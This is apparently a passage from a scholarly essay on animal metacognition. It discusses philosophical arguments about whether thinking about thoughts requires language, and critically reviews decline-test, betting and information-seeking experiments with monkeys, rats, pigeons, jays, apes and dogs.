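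The same difficulty arises when a monkey declines a memory test. It might be thinking "I have forgotten the picture", "this is a hard one" or "I probably won't get food". Each would explain why it declines, but only the first is about its memory. A human subject can say which thought she had, and can answer further questions if her first answer is unclear. This is the main reason a shared language matters for recognising second-order thoughts.

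Observers still have to check what people say against what they do. Pompe-Alama imagines a neighbour who says he is saving for a summer holiday and then walks into the casino where he usually loses money. Most of us would trust his behaviour more than his words. (Language models present the opposite problem to the monkey, since they readily produce sentences about themselves and the doubt is whether any thought lies behind them.)

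Couto thinks Davidson never denied that creatures without language think, and held only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. On her reading, describing a dog as believing something can be useful, as it can be for a heat-seeking missile, but that doesn't make the description literally true. She points out that Davidson called an early version of his view a proposal that we need not accept. However, a 1991 passage that Ludwig quotes is hard to read this way. In it, Davidson writes that only communication can provide the concept of objectivity, which is a claim about what a creature needs to have the concept, not about what observers can confirm.

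Even as a claim about recognition, "never" may be too strong. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them. Couto replies that we can't tell whether the adults have noticed an error or are only adjusting their behaviour. Davidson had compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so it won't overflow, since neither the dog nor the bathtub learns a concept. Couto's reply is fair for the vervets, but experiments can rule out some descriptions of what an animal thinks, even if they can't narrow them down to one. For instance, if a monkey declines a memory test before the test appears, it can't be reacting to how hard the answers look.

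### Bermúdez's argument from vehicles

Bermúdez disagrees with Davidson about first-order thought. In his 2003 book *Thinking Without Words*, he argues that some animals and infants think, because they make decisions by reasoning about the consequences of their actions. But he denies that they can think about thoughts. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a chapter from a later printing, Bermúdez (2007) argues that a thought can be the object of another thought only if it has a suitable vehicle, which is something that carries the thought as a row of printed words carries a statement. According to him, only sentences of a public language are suitable.

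Bermúdez gave a more detailed version of the argument in 2018, which Bernués and Jorba (2025) set out step by step in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*. Suppose a detective asks herself whether some muddy boots support her belief that the gardener is guilty. She has to consider that belief consciously, so she needs to hold it in mind in some form. According to Bermúdez, this form must be either a sentence or an image, and it must show how the thought is built from its parts, because the logical relations between thoughts depend on that structure.

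Bermúdez argues that sentences reveal this structure and images don't. A mental picture of a cat on a mat, for example, fits both the thought that the cat is on the mat and the thought that the mat is under the cat. Some philosophers believe the brain uses an inner code of something like sentences, called the language of thought, but nobody is conscious of those sentences. This leaves the sentences of ordinary languages. Bermúdez thinks people mostly use them in inner speech, though he allows that they might also speak them aloud, write them down or picture them in writing.

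Bermúdez restricts the argument to thoughts about propositional attitudes. In a later chapter, he says that thinking about perceptual states is much less demanding, and that the question of whether it requires language doesn't arise. A creature without language could represent that a rival *sees* some food but not that the rival *believes* the food is under a box. It could also change its beliefs when the evidence changed, but it could not consider whether the evidence was good enough.

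Bermúdez notes that the best-known evidence for animal metacognition concerns uncertainty about perceptual judgements. So a monkey that skips an ambiguous pattern of dots would not be a counterexample to his argument, even if it knew that it was unsure. The restriction is harder to apply to memory. A monkey that judges it has forgotten a picture is thinking about one of its memories, but remembering a picture may not involve remembering *that* anything is the case.

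### Thoughts, vehicles and inner speech

Bermúdez concludes that the vehicles must be public sentences by eliminating the alternatives. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, finds this unconvincing because Bermúdez admits that we have little idea what vehicles wordless thoughts have, and he can hardly have eliminated a vehicle without knowing what it is. Butterfill also objects that an argument by elimination does not explain why we should be able to think only about thoughts we have expressed in sentences.

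Lurz (2007), in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, argues that Bermúdez, at least on one interpretation, has confused either thoughts with their vehicles, or the vehicles with the representations people use to hold thoughts in mind. For example, a woman may remember what her colleague claimed yesterday, though not his words, and think he was wrong. She is thinking about his claim, not about a sentence. She may use a sentence of her own to keep the claim in mind, but it doesn't follow that this sentence is what carries the claim in her brain.

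Bermúdez could answer that she will have to put the claim into words to work out what follows from it. This is plausible for a complicated claim. But a monkey does not have to work out what follows from a memory to judge that it has forgotten something, so this answer gives little reason to deny that it can make that judgement.

Bernués and Jorba object that the evidence from psychology does not support Bermúdez's account of inner speech. They cite a 1981 experiment by Jonathan Evans and P. G. Brooks, who asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Participants who had to keep repeating a counting sequence, which blocks inner speech, did no worse than the others and answered faster. Bernués and Jorba also cite a study by Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus, in which adults watched silent cartoons and chose the most plausible ending. To choose well, they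 had to work out what a character believed. They did worse overall when they had to repeat words from headphones at the same time, but they could still attribute beliefs.

Bernués and Jorba consider the evidence about reasoning conclusive, but the logic experiment is weaker than they suggest because its problems were already in sentences, and Bermúdez accepts written or spoken sentences as vehicles for thought. The cartoons are better evidence because they contained no words. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal studied a brain-damaged man who may be better evidence still. He could not produce or understand sentences, but he could reason about causes and about other people's minds. Salay (2022), in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge*, warns against drawing a large conclusion from one patient.

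All of these people had learned a language earlier in life, so the results count only against the claim that people need inner speech *while* they think about thoughts. People might still need language to develop the ability. To test that, researchers have to study infants, or people who grew up with little shared language.

Bernués and Jorba also mention people who report that they have no inner speech. These people do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but there is no sign that they can't reflect on their thoughts. This would be a serious problem for Bermúdez if the reports are accurate, but people may be wrong about how much they talk to themselves.

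Another of their objections doesn't depend on experiments. Inner speech is often very short. Someone may think just "supermarket!" when the full thought is "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes". Bermúdez says that such fragments are usually not much use for bringing a complete thought to mind. But when challenged that even full sentences can be ambiguous, he replies that unconscious processes settle what they mean. If so, those processes could also settle what "supermarket!" means, and the extra words seem unnecessary.

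Bermúdez could insist that the thinker needs the full sentence because it reveals the thought's structure. But ordinary sentences can mislead about logical structure, which is one reason logicians use formal languages. Few people talk to themselves in formal logic, even when they are thinking about their own reasoning. Bermúdez might try to distinguish what fixes a thought's meaning from what reveals its structure, but Bernués and Jorba find no such distinction in his reply.

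Critics of the claim that second-order thought needs a language allow that inner speech often helps people reflect. This weaker claim seems much easier to defend, since people can check a long argument more easily when they have it in words. But it doesn't follow that a creature without words can't have thoughts about its own mind.

### Positions that give language a smaller role

Proust's account of procedural metacognition relies mostly on feelings, which she proposes have a format that does not use concepts. The judgement "my memory is weak" picks out a thing, the memory, and attributes a property to it. Not every representation has these two parts. A person can register that it is raining without picking out any object that rains. Proust suggests that an animal can similarly register its chances of remembering as a stronger or weaker feeling that things are going well or badly, which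 makes it continue or give up.

On Proust's account, a creature without language could regulate its thinking quite flexibly, even in unfamiliar tasks. But it could not think of its uncertainty as a state of mind or wonder whether another animal was uncertain. We should therefore expect to find metacognition in some species that don't understand what others believe. Her proposal explains how metacognition is possible without language, but it does not settle her dispute with Carruthers and Williams over what such a feeling is about.

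Implicit metacognition already helps to control thinking within one brain. Shea and colleagues propose that humans also have the explicit kind because it lets them share information about how reliable their thinking is. A hunter's brain can automatically give more weight to a clear view of a rabbit than to a faint rustle. It has no direct access to how clearly his companion sees the rabbit, so she has to tell him. Shea and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of people made better perceptual decisions when they told each other how confident they were. In a bolder version of the hypothesis, explicit metacognition evolved for sharing this information, and people came to use it on their own thinking only as a side effect.

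If this is right, animals without such communication should have only the implicit kind. Shea and colleagues suggest a way to test this. Experimenters would train an animal to bet on its own decisions and then reverse the rule, so that seeking a reward succeeds after decisions that are probably wrong and fails after decisions that are probably right. They expect an animal with explicit metacognition to be able to learn the new rule. But an animal may be able to learn it in a simpler way. If a private signal works like Hampton's light on the cage wall, an animal could learn that the signal's meaning has changed. Success would therefore not clearly show that the animal had explicit metacognition.

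Cecilia Heyes, who co-wrote that paper, and several colleagues have since proposed that people learn explicit metacognition from one another. This fits some of Shea and colleagues' examples. Someone who runs out of animals to name in a word game can learn from other people to try farm animals, then pets. Shea and colleagues also explain how to tell cultural learning from genetic inheritance. If the ability is mainly genetic, it should appear early in childhood without instruction and vary little between cultures. If people learn it from others, it should depend more on where they grow up and what their elders teach them. If so, a child who grew up with very little communication would have ordinary implicit control but weak explicit metacognition. An animal might lack explicit metacognition mainly because nobody had taught it, so training in shared signs could help.

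Salay gives language another role, as a tool that turns a difficult problem into an easier one. Her main example concerns relations between relations, which is a different sense of "second-order" from thoughts about thoughts. Two apples and two shoes are alike in that each pair consists of matching things. Chimpanzees find it hard to recognise this kind of likeness, but in a 1997 study, Roger Thompson and colleagues found that they could do so after learning to associate one plastic token with matching pairs and another with non-matching pairs. Salay argues that the chimpanzees then only had to check whether the tokens were the same, a first-order task, instead of comparing the relations.

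She argues that words work in the same way for people, so their success can be explained without a special inner ability. She predicts that an animal's performance will depend on how well it learns symbols and how complex those symbols are, and that an animal without any symbols will fail at these problems.

If her account also applies to thoughts about thoughts, it makes reports harder to interpret. A chimpanzee might learn to choose a plastic token for "unsure" whenever it hesitated, and then learn to ask for help whenever it had chosen that token. It would be accurately reporting its own state in signs that we share, but at each step it would be responding only to its hesitation or to the token.

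## Experiments that let an animal decline a test

When an animal can decline a test, experimenters can vary when it may decline, what it gets for declining and what it has had a chance to learn, then check which simpler explanations still fit its behavior. J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first experiment of this kind, with a bottlenosed dolphin, in 1995.

In one experiment, a dolphin heard a repeating tone and swam to one of two paddles, "high" or "low". "High" was right only for a tone of 2,100 hertz, and "low" for anything from 1,200 to 2,099. A right answer earned food, and a wrong one led to a timeout, a wait with no chance of food. The dolphin could also decline the test and get an easier tone instead. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that it declined most often when the tone was 14 hertz below the high one, or about an eighth of a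 semitone. This was close to the pitch at which it was equally likely to give either answer.

They also explain that this result proves little, because the dolphin may have come to dislike tones just below 2,100 hertz and learned to get rid of them. Responding to those tones had mostly led to timeouts, while declining them led to an easy trial.

To rule out that explanation, Smith's group designed a task in which no single stimulus was always the hard one. Two rhesus monkeys saw a pair of rectangles filled with lit dots and judged whether the densities were the same or different. The experimenters kept adjusting the difference in density to the monkeys' recent performance and mixed trials at several overall densities. The monkeys declined most often when the difference was hardest to judge, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six humans.

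A dislike of certain densities can't explain this, but the monkeys could still have used the perceived size of the difference as a cue. Smith and colleagues reply that it matters what the animal is unsure about. If an animal could report being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular, nobody would call the report a reaction to a stimulus. That seems right about proofs, but the difference between two densities is much closer to perception. An animal could decline whenever the perceived difference falls in a middle range, just as it could with a perceived density.

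### Choosing before the test appears

Memory tests take the hard stimulus out of view. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes an experiment by Smith's group in which two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys saw a series of pictures and then a single picture. They could respond that it had been in the series, that it hadn't, or that they didn't know. Each picture was in the series as often as it was outside it, so no particular picture indicated a hard trial. The monkeys tended to decline to answer when their memory of the picture was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. However, they saw all three options together, so they may have declined only because neither answer attracted them strongly enough.

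Hampton removed this possibility in his 2001 experiment by having the monkey choose whether to take the test before any answers were on the screen. The original picture appeared, along with three others, only if the monkey took the test. It got a peanut for picking the original and a less attractive food for declining the test.

On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start. From the first session, the monkeys declined these tests more often than normal ones, so they had not needed to learn how such trials usually turned out. He also varied the delay. The monkeys were less accurate after long delays and declined more often, but they stayed accurate on the long-delay tests they chose to take.

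An observer in the room could also have noticed a long delay or a missing picture. The accuracy advantage on long-delay tests is better evidence that the monkeys used private information, because a monkey that used only the length of the delay would not have had that advantage. The obvious candidate is the strength of the memory trace.

The timing of the decision has made a large difference with apes. Experimenters let orangutans and gorillas choose between looking for two grapes under one of several cups and taking one grape from a safe cup. Both species tended to take the safe grape when they lacked information about where the two grapes were. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment declined the tests it should have declined. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, suggest that response competition or associative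 learning may explain the other apes' success. They also describe an experiment in which rhesus monkeys did better when they could see the test pictures while deciding whether to take the test, perhaps because the right picture looked familiar.

### The accuracy test with pigeons and rats

The comparison between chosen and forced tests comes from a 1999 study of pigeons by Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth. They reasoned that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate on both, though formal models have since shown that its accuracy can differ. In their study and a 2008 study by Jennifer Sutton and Shettleworth, pigeons could earn food by declining a memory test. Neither study found convincing evidence that the birds monitored their memories. Shettleworth and her colleagues concluded that pigeons either lack this ability or show it so reluctantly that experimenters can hardly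 detect it.

Smith and colleagues use the pigeons' failure as evidence about monkeys. Pigeons are very good at learning associations, so they should have shown the monkeys' pattern if the usual cues and rewards were enough to produce it. Their failure counts against the suggestion that any animal would pass with enough training, but little else, because a pigeon can fail for reasons unrelated to metacognition. According to *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, the early studies used only three pigeons each, and later studies with other tasks found positive evidence.

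Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's method for eight rats. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting two to eight seconds, and later had to press one lever if it was shorter than about four seconds and another if it was longer. On two-thirds of trials, the rat could first choose to take or decline this test by putting its nose into one of two openings. A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined difficult tests more often than easy ones, and they did worse on difficult tests when they had no choice than when they had chosen to take them. Foote and Crystal concluded in *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007) that rats know when they don't know the answer.

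The blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (Putanumonit, 2022) objects that only three of the eight rats made any real use of the option to decline. It proposes that these three had learned to sort the noises into short, medium and long, and to decline the medium ones (about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds). This would explain why they sometimes declined noises that they almost never got wrong, since a rat is more likely to mistake a fairly short noise for a medium one than for a long one.

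His rule is a version of declining in a middle band, and it fits two of his three rats better than the third. The third rat got more than 95% of easy tests right when it had to take them, but it declined at least half of them when it was allowed to. His rule could explain this only if the rat often heard a two-second noise as lasting three and a half seconds. It seems more likely that the rat declined because it liked getting three guaranteed pellets.

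A response-strength model can also explain the original result, so Foote designed a new experiment to rule it out. *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) describes this version, in which a rat could ask to hear the noise again before answering, and got one pellet for asking. On other trials it had to hear the noise again, or had to answer at once. Foote assumed that a rat is sometimes in a good state for the task and sometimes in a poor one, and that the state lasts for the whole trial. If the rat knows its state, it will ask for a repeat when the state is poor. It should therefore do worse after repeats it chose than after forced repeats, because forced repeats also happen when the state is good. She expected simpler models to predict no difference.

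Seven rats completed the experiment. On difficult noises they were about five percentage points less accurate after chosen repeats than after forced ones, as she had predicted. But they asked for a repeat on 67% of difficult trials and 64% of easy ones. That difference is not reliable, so they were not using the option mainly to deal with difficulty.

The five-point gap is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the simple subject from the earlier calculation, which reads only a noisy percept, asks for a repeat whenever its first percept of a hard stimulus falls in the middle band, and then answers from the sum of its two percepts. It will be right on about 70% of the trials it chose to repeat and 76% of those it was forced to repeat. On the easiest stimuli the gap shrinks to about two points. The two rates would be equal if the subject ignored the first hearing, but a rat has no reason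 to ignore it. A sleepy or distracted rat could also produce the gap, if it tended both to make errors and to choose the easy pellet.

### Taking away the rewards for declining

Many of these experiments gave the animal food for declining. *The Comparative Study of Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the response-strength model, treats this as a serious weakness because the food gives the animal a reason to decline that is unrelated to being unsure.

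In 2006 Michael Beran, Smith and others removed that reason. Two rhesus monkeys judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number. This number changed between sessions, and the experimenters never showed it. A monkey that declined got no food, hint or easier trial, and moved on to a randomly chosen next trial. The monkeys still declined most often when the number of dots was close to the central number.

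A monkey that declines a trial it would probably get wrong still avoids a timeout, so it may reach its next food sooner. Smith and colleagues answer that declining saves time only if the animal declines the right trials. If it declined every trial it would never eat, and if it declined easy ones it would delay food it was almost sure to get. They conclude that anyone who explains declining by faster rewards has to assume the monitoring that the explanation was supposed to replace. The monkey does have to pick out the right trials, but it can do that by declining whenever its percept falls within a middle band.

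A monkey could also learn which trials to decline from the outcome of each trial. In a second experiment from 2006, Smith's group withheld feedback from two monkeys until the end of each block of trials. Each monkey then received all the rewards it had earned, followed by all the timeouts, so it could not connect any outcome with a particular pattern. One monkey still declined in an orderly way, and continued to do so when the experimenters moved it to new ranges of density, where it had received immediate feedback only on the easiest patterns.

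This monkey's choices were informative because it misplaced the boundary between sparse and dense. There were 26 levels of density, and "sparse" was right for the first 13, but the monkey switched from answering "sparse" to "dense" at around level 9. It declined most often near level 9, and less often the further a pattern was from there in either direction. It declined levels 6 and 13 equally often, even though it was right 95% of the time at level 6 and only 24% of the time at level 13. If it had been avoiding the patterns it was rewarded for least often, it would have declined level 13 far more.

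So past rewards for each pattern do not explain this monkey's choices, but the choices didn't track its chances of being right either. The monkey declined tests where it was undecided, and took tests at level 13 that it usually got wrong. The scrambled feedback gave it little chance to discover its mistake. Still, it seems to have based its choices on how evenly matched its two answers were, as a model of competing answers predicts.

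In *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) delayed feedback and gave humans and monkeys a series of different kinds of tasks. A monkey that had learned to sort sparse patterns from dense ones might next have to sort short lines from long ones, or round ellipses from flat ones. The brightness of the picture didn't help in some of the new tasks, but the monkeys still declined the hardest trials.

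A monkey can't learn from dots which ellipses are hard, so this design makes it very unlikely that the monkeys had learned a list of stimuli to avoid. They could still have carried over a more general habit, such as declining whenever neither answer is much stronger than the other. Such a habit is fairly sophisticated, since it applies to any judgement the monkey can make, but a monkey can respond to the state of a judgement in this way without having any thought about the judgement.

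Researchers have tried similar changes with memory tests. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) ran several tests of whether monkeys' use of the option to decline would generalise. As in Hampton's first experiments, monkeys in studies of this kind declined more often after longer delays, or when the experimenter had given them nothing to remember. These results make it less likely that the monkeys relied on a peculiarity of one procedure, but a weak memory trace would be a good cue for declining in every version.

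### Betting on an answer already given

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace reversed Hampton's order and asked monkeys about their confidence after they had answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the procedure. A rhesus monkey saw six pictures, then nine pictures together, one of which had been among the six. It touched the picture it took to be the repeat and then chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer had been right and nothing if it had been wrong, while the low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after errors.

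Betting after the answer rules out response competition, because the monkey has already answered when the icons appear. But the monkey could still use cues from answering. For instance, it could learn to bet low after a slow answer, without any further information about its memory. Kornell and his colleagues also found that monkeys could transfer their use of the icons from one task to another. This rules out cues that work in only one task, but slow answers tend to be less accurate in many tasks, so monkeys could also transfer the use of hesitation as a cue.

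A low bet also does not show that the monkey judged its own choice to be probably wrong, a judgment that Fleming and Daw's simplest first-order model cannot produce. With nine pictures to choose from, a monkey might think its answer more likely to be correct than any other and still prefer the small certain reward.

Later experiments varied the bet. In one described by Subias and colleagues, rhesus monkeys gained or lost tokens, so a high bet on a wrong answer made them lose tokens they already had. The monkeys bet sensibly both before and after the test. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, four monkeys bet with waiting time instead, on the assumption that an animal will wait longer for a reward if it is more confident of getting one. Waiting times distinguished right answers from wrong ones for all four monkeys, in both a memory task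 and a perceptual one. But Subias and colleagues also report a comparison in which monkeys' confidence judgements were more consistent within memory or within perception than between the two. This makes it less likely that a single monitoring ability explains every result.

Chimpanzees have shown confidence in their answers by walking to collect a reward. Beran and colleagues gave them a memory test on a computer, and food for right answers arrived at a dispenser some distance away. A chimpanzee lost the food if it didn't get there in time, and it had to leave before getting any feedback. The chimpanzees set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones. This method needs much less training than betting with icons, so the animals had fewer chances to learn incidental cues. A chimpanzee might still set off because it expects food, which is a first-order thought.

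When Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues changed the contrast of the pictures in a memory test, the monkeys' confidence, as measured by their bets, changed too, although their accuracy did not. People make similar mistakes when something is easy to see or read. The result suggests that the monkeys were not simply betting according to the strength of their memories, and it fits Proust's idea that animals use signals such as ease of processing. It also fits the suggestion that the monkeys had learned to bet more on clear pictures, because clear pictures are often easier to remember outside the laboratory. The experiment gives better evidence that confidence can change independently of memory than about the nature of confidence.

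### Capuchins and the middle response

If macaques decline hard trials only because they have learned a third response for pictures in the middle of the range, other monkeys that can learn a third response should decline hard trials too. Beran and his colleagues tested this in 2009 with six capuchins, which alternated between two tasks. In one, they classified patterns as sparse, middle or dense, and earned food for calling the intermediate patterns "middle". In the other, they could classify the same patterns only as sparse or dense, and the third response let them decline the trial. The capuchins used the "middle" response easily and accurately, but almost never declined.

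Choosing "middle" earned food, while declining earned only the chance to avoid a timeout. Beran's group therefore made declining more worthwhile. They lengthened the timeout to 90 seconds, long enough for a capuchin to complete about thirty trials, and removed the easiest patterns so that the monkeys could not do well enough by answering everything. Five of the six still hardly declined. The sixth declined more often, but the experimenters suspected that after so much alternation it had begun to treat declining and "middle" as the same response.

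Smith and colleagues conclude that declining and answering "middle" depend on different processes, and that capuchins barely monitor the signal that macaques use when they decline. The experiment does show that a monkey able to learn a response to middling patterns won't necessarily decline them. In related work on macaques, Subias and colleagues report that a simultaneous second task impaired the monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy on the perceptual task. If declining were only another perceptual answer, it would be odd for the second task to impair the confidence judgements alone.

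The other interpretation is that the test suits capuchins badly. The longer timeout made up for some of the difference in reward, but avoiding a wait is not the same incentive as receiving food, so the two tasks never became equivalent. Capuchins also tolerate risk well. They began to decline when Beran's group later made guessing much less rewarding, although Subias and colleagues note that they still did so at a fairly low rate.

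Results from other tasks are just as mixed. Kazuo Fujita tested two capuchins on a memory task, and they declined the test more often after longer delays. But they also accepted tests they were likely to fail, and only one did better on chosen tests than on forced ones. In another experiment, capuchins preferred the tasks they were better at, but choosing did not significantly improve their accuracy. Beran's group gave capuchins a version of the chimpanzees' walking test, and their movements reflected whether they had been right, though less precisely and flexibly than the chimpanzees' had.

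Both readings are probably partly true. The walking test and the riskier guessing task show that capuchins have some usable information about how well they are doing. But they have needed more favourable conditions than macaques to show it, and they have transferred it less well to new tasks. A tolerance for risk might explain why capuchins seldom decline, but it does not obviously explain the poor transfer.

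### Three jays out of seven

The most recent bird experiment shows that results can depend heavily on the individual bird. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) tested seven jays, members of the crow family that hide food to eat later. They note that large-billed crows, pigeons and bantams had passed tests of their confidence in answers they had already given, but failed when they had to judge their memory before answering.

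Each jay watched an experimenter put its favourite food under one of two red cups and its second favourite under a blue cup. The experimenter then shuffled the red cups, either once or three to four times, and the jay could lift one of the three cups. Lifting the blue cup was a way of declining the test, since the jay knew what was under it. Each bird had 88 trials, half of them easy and half difficult.

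| Jay | Declined, easy trials | Declined, difficult trials | Right on difficult trials it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Dolci, Jaylo and Poe declined most of the difficult trials and did well on those they took. Loconsole and colleagues argue that the animals were judging their own knowledge, and that if they had only been counting shuffles, they would have been right about half the time on the difficult trials they took.

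This argument depends on the three birds doing no better than chance on difficult trials when they could not decline, and the experiment had no forced trials to test that. If Dolci could follow three or four shuffles well enough to be right 83% of the time, she would have scored 83% even if she had declined trials at random. Her score also comes from only about twelve difficult trials, and Jaylo took only about eleven. All three cups were in front of the birds when they chose, so response competition is possible too.

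Loconsole and colleagues doubt that the other four birds lack the ability altogether. They suggest that the birds may have differed in boldness or self-control, or that some cared less about losing because they had plenty of food elsewhere. The table gives some support to a difference of degree, since Chinook and Stuka both declined difficult trials several times as often as easy ones. The study doesn't count them as successes because it tested whether each bird declined more than half the difficult trials, and a bird can be selective without declining that often. Godot, however, took nearly every difficult trial and lost more often than it won.

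Such differences between individuals also make it hard to generalize from a few animals to a whole species. If an experimenter had tested only three jays, the number of birds used in the early pigeon studies, all three might easily have succeeded, or none.

### What the animals respond to

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning can't fully explain their behavior. They rate the evidence as strong for chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques, mixed for capuchins and weak for lemurs, although much of the evidence for apes comes from watching them search for hidden food. Methods probably explain part of the difference between apes and macaques. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that an animal usually needs many hundreds of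 trials to learn to use the standard decline option well, and researchers have given apes other tasks with a similar logic.

The case for macaques is strong because many different experiments agree, but none of those described here rules out every simpler explanation on its own. Hampton's monkeys chose in advance but received food for declining, while Beran's received nothing for declining but chose with the answers available. A critic could therefore propose a different cue for each experiment, though this becomes less plausible as the list of cues grows. Subias and colleagues recommend testing the same animals with several methods, so that one explanation would have to cover all the results.

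One fairly simple explanation covers most of these results. The monkey has an internal signal that varies with how well a judgement or a memory is going, such as the strength of a memory trace or the closeness of two competing answers. It can use this signal in new tasks, before or after answering, without being directly rewarded for doing so. Using the signal takes more than a learned dislike of certain pictures. The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it, and this explanation requires only the first. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* accordingly classes the monkeys' choices as procedural metacognition, along with those of two- and three-year-old children who avoid uncertain choices.

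A monkey might also represent the signal as its own uncertainty. But doing so would earn it no more food in any of these experiments, because it only has to act on the signal.

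## How animals search, hesitate and use their own experience

Animals need long training to use a decline option, but almost none to look for something. A traveller who isn't sure she packed her passport opens her bag and checks. Some animals also check before they choose, and researchers have tried to find out whether they do this because they know they lack information.

### Looking before choosing

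In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children a choice between two tubes, one of which held a reward. The tubes lay side by side with their openings towards the subject, who had to touch the correct tube first to get the reward. The experimenter filled the tube either in full view of the subject or behind a screen (described in Belger and Bräuer 2018, *Metacognition in dogs*). All three groups spontaneously bent down to look into the tubes more often when they had not seen where the reward went. Call and Carpenter concluded that the subjects had access to their own mental states.

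Nate Kornell and his colleagues suggested that animals in such tests may just follow a rule like "find the food". A hungry animal that saw the food go into the left tube doesn't need to search, so it reaches for that tube. If it didn't see where the food went, it searches. The animal has a belief about the food's location only in the first case, but it doesn't need to think about its beliefs in either.

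Call's 2010 experiments made it less plausible that apes search by a rigid routine. Apes looked into the tubes less often when the experimenter shook them first, which gave another clue to where the food was. How often they looked also depended on how good the food was, how long ago they had seen it and how much effort looking took. Call compared this to people, who check for a passport more readily than for a tram ticket, and more readily if they packed it yesterday than five minutes ago. In about a fifth of trials, the apes looked only into the empty tube and then chose the other one, so they did not simply search until they saw food.

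These results count against response competition, because better food should make an ape grab sooner and look less. But they are weaker evidence for metacognition than they seem. Carruthers would say that an ape is more anxious about losing better food, and that this anxiety makes it check. A long delay weakens the memory, which could prompt checking directly, without the ape judging how well it remembers. An ape that finds one tube empty can infer that the food is in the other by thinking about the tubes, not about its own knowledge. So a more flexible version of the default explanation remains possible, in which the animal searches until it has a firm enough belief about where the food is.

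Manuel Bohn and colleagues tested whether apes search only for food. Chimpanzees and orangutans saw food out of reach and had to choose a tool to get it. They peeked over a barrier at the tools more often when they had not already seen the tools. So the apes did not search only for food, but they could still have been following a general habit of looking for whatever they needed next.

### Looking for the right thing

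An animal that registers what it doesn't know should look where it can find that out, whereas a general urge to search gives it no reason to choose one place over another. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) therefore gave capuchins two ways to look.

Nine monkeys chose among three cups, each with a top and a bottom compartment. One cup had food in both compartments, and the others had food in only one. A monkey could stand to see into the top compartments or crouch to see into the bottom ones through a transparent stand. The experimenters let it watch them fill the top compartments, the bottom ones, both or neither. A monkey that had seen them fill only the top compartments should have crouched, and one that had seen them fill only the bottom ones should have stood.

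The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they did not adjust their peeking to the information they lacked. In the first experiment, they stood up more often when they had seen nothing than in the other conditions, probably because they began peeking as soon as they could see the cups. This was often before the experimenters had finished filling the cups and started to count peeks. The difference disappeared in a second experiment, when Jordan and colleagues kept the cups too far away to peek into until they had filled them all.

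Jordan and colleagues still conclude that the monkeys detected gaps in their knowledge, because they searched more when information was missing. Their second experiment casts doubt on this, because the monkeys did not peek reliably less when they had watched all the food go into the cups than when they had watched none of it. They may have peeked because they couldn't see inside the cups, regardless of what they already knew. However, each monkey had only 16 trials, and four pieces of food in three cups are hard to keep track of, so checking might have been worthwhile even after watching.

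A third experiment gave sixteen monkeys a choice of four cups, only one of which was open and contained food. In some trials every cup was open, and the monkey had to find the food, which it could see only from below. In others every cup contained food, and the monkey had to find the one without a lid, which it could do by looking from above. The monkeys first saw the cups on another stand, so they could know which problem they faced. They again peeked more when small screens hid the cups, but not in the more useful direction. They chose correctly on 36% of trials with the screens and 68% without them, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

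Jordan and colleagues argue that the rule "find the food" cannot explain this searching, because the monkeys also peeked when every cup contained food. That seems right, but a rule such as "look when something blocks the view" would explain the searching. They also point out that the results fit Hampton's idea of a memory flag, since a monkey could not know from a flag alone whether to stand or crouch.

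If the monkeys had searched in the right direction, their behavior would have been much harder to explain as a default response. It still wouldn't have proved second-order thought, since a monkey could want to find out which cups have lids without thinking about its own ignorance.

### Dogs at a fence

Belger and Bräuer adapted Call's method for dogs. An experimenter put a reward behind one of two V-shaped fences, and the dog had to choose which fence to walk around. Before choosing, it could check through a narrow gap at the corner of each V. In the first experiment, 48 dogs searched for food or their favourite toy. They checked more often when a curtain had hidden the experimenter's movements, as did 24 other dogs in a second experiment. In the first experiment, the dogs checked less in the second session than in the first, so they had probably not learned during the test that checking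 helped them find the reward.

Unlike the apes, the dogs checked equally often whether the experimenter had hidden sausage or dry food, though they evidently knew which it was, because they ran faster towards sausage. They checked on 28% of trials after a five-second delay and 35% after two minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After two minutes they still found the food 91% of the time, so there was little forgetting for them to detect. But Call's apes were about as accurate, and they did check more after longer delays.

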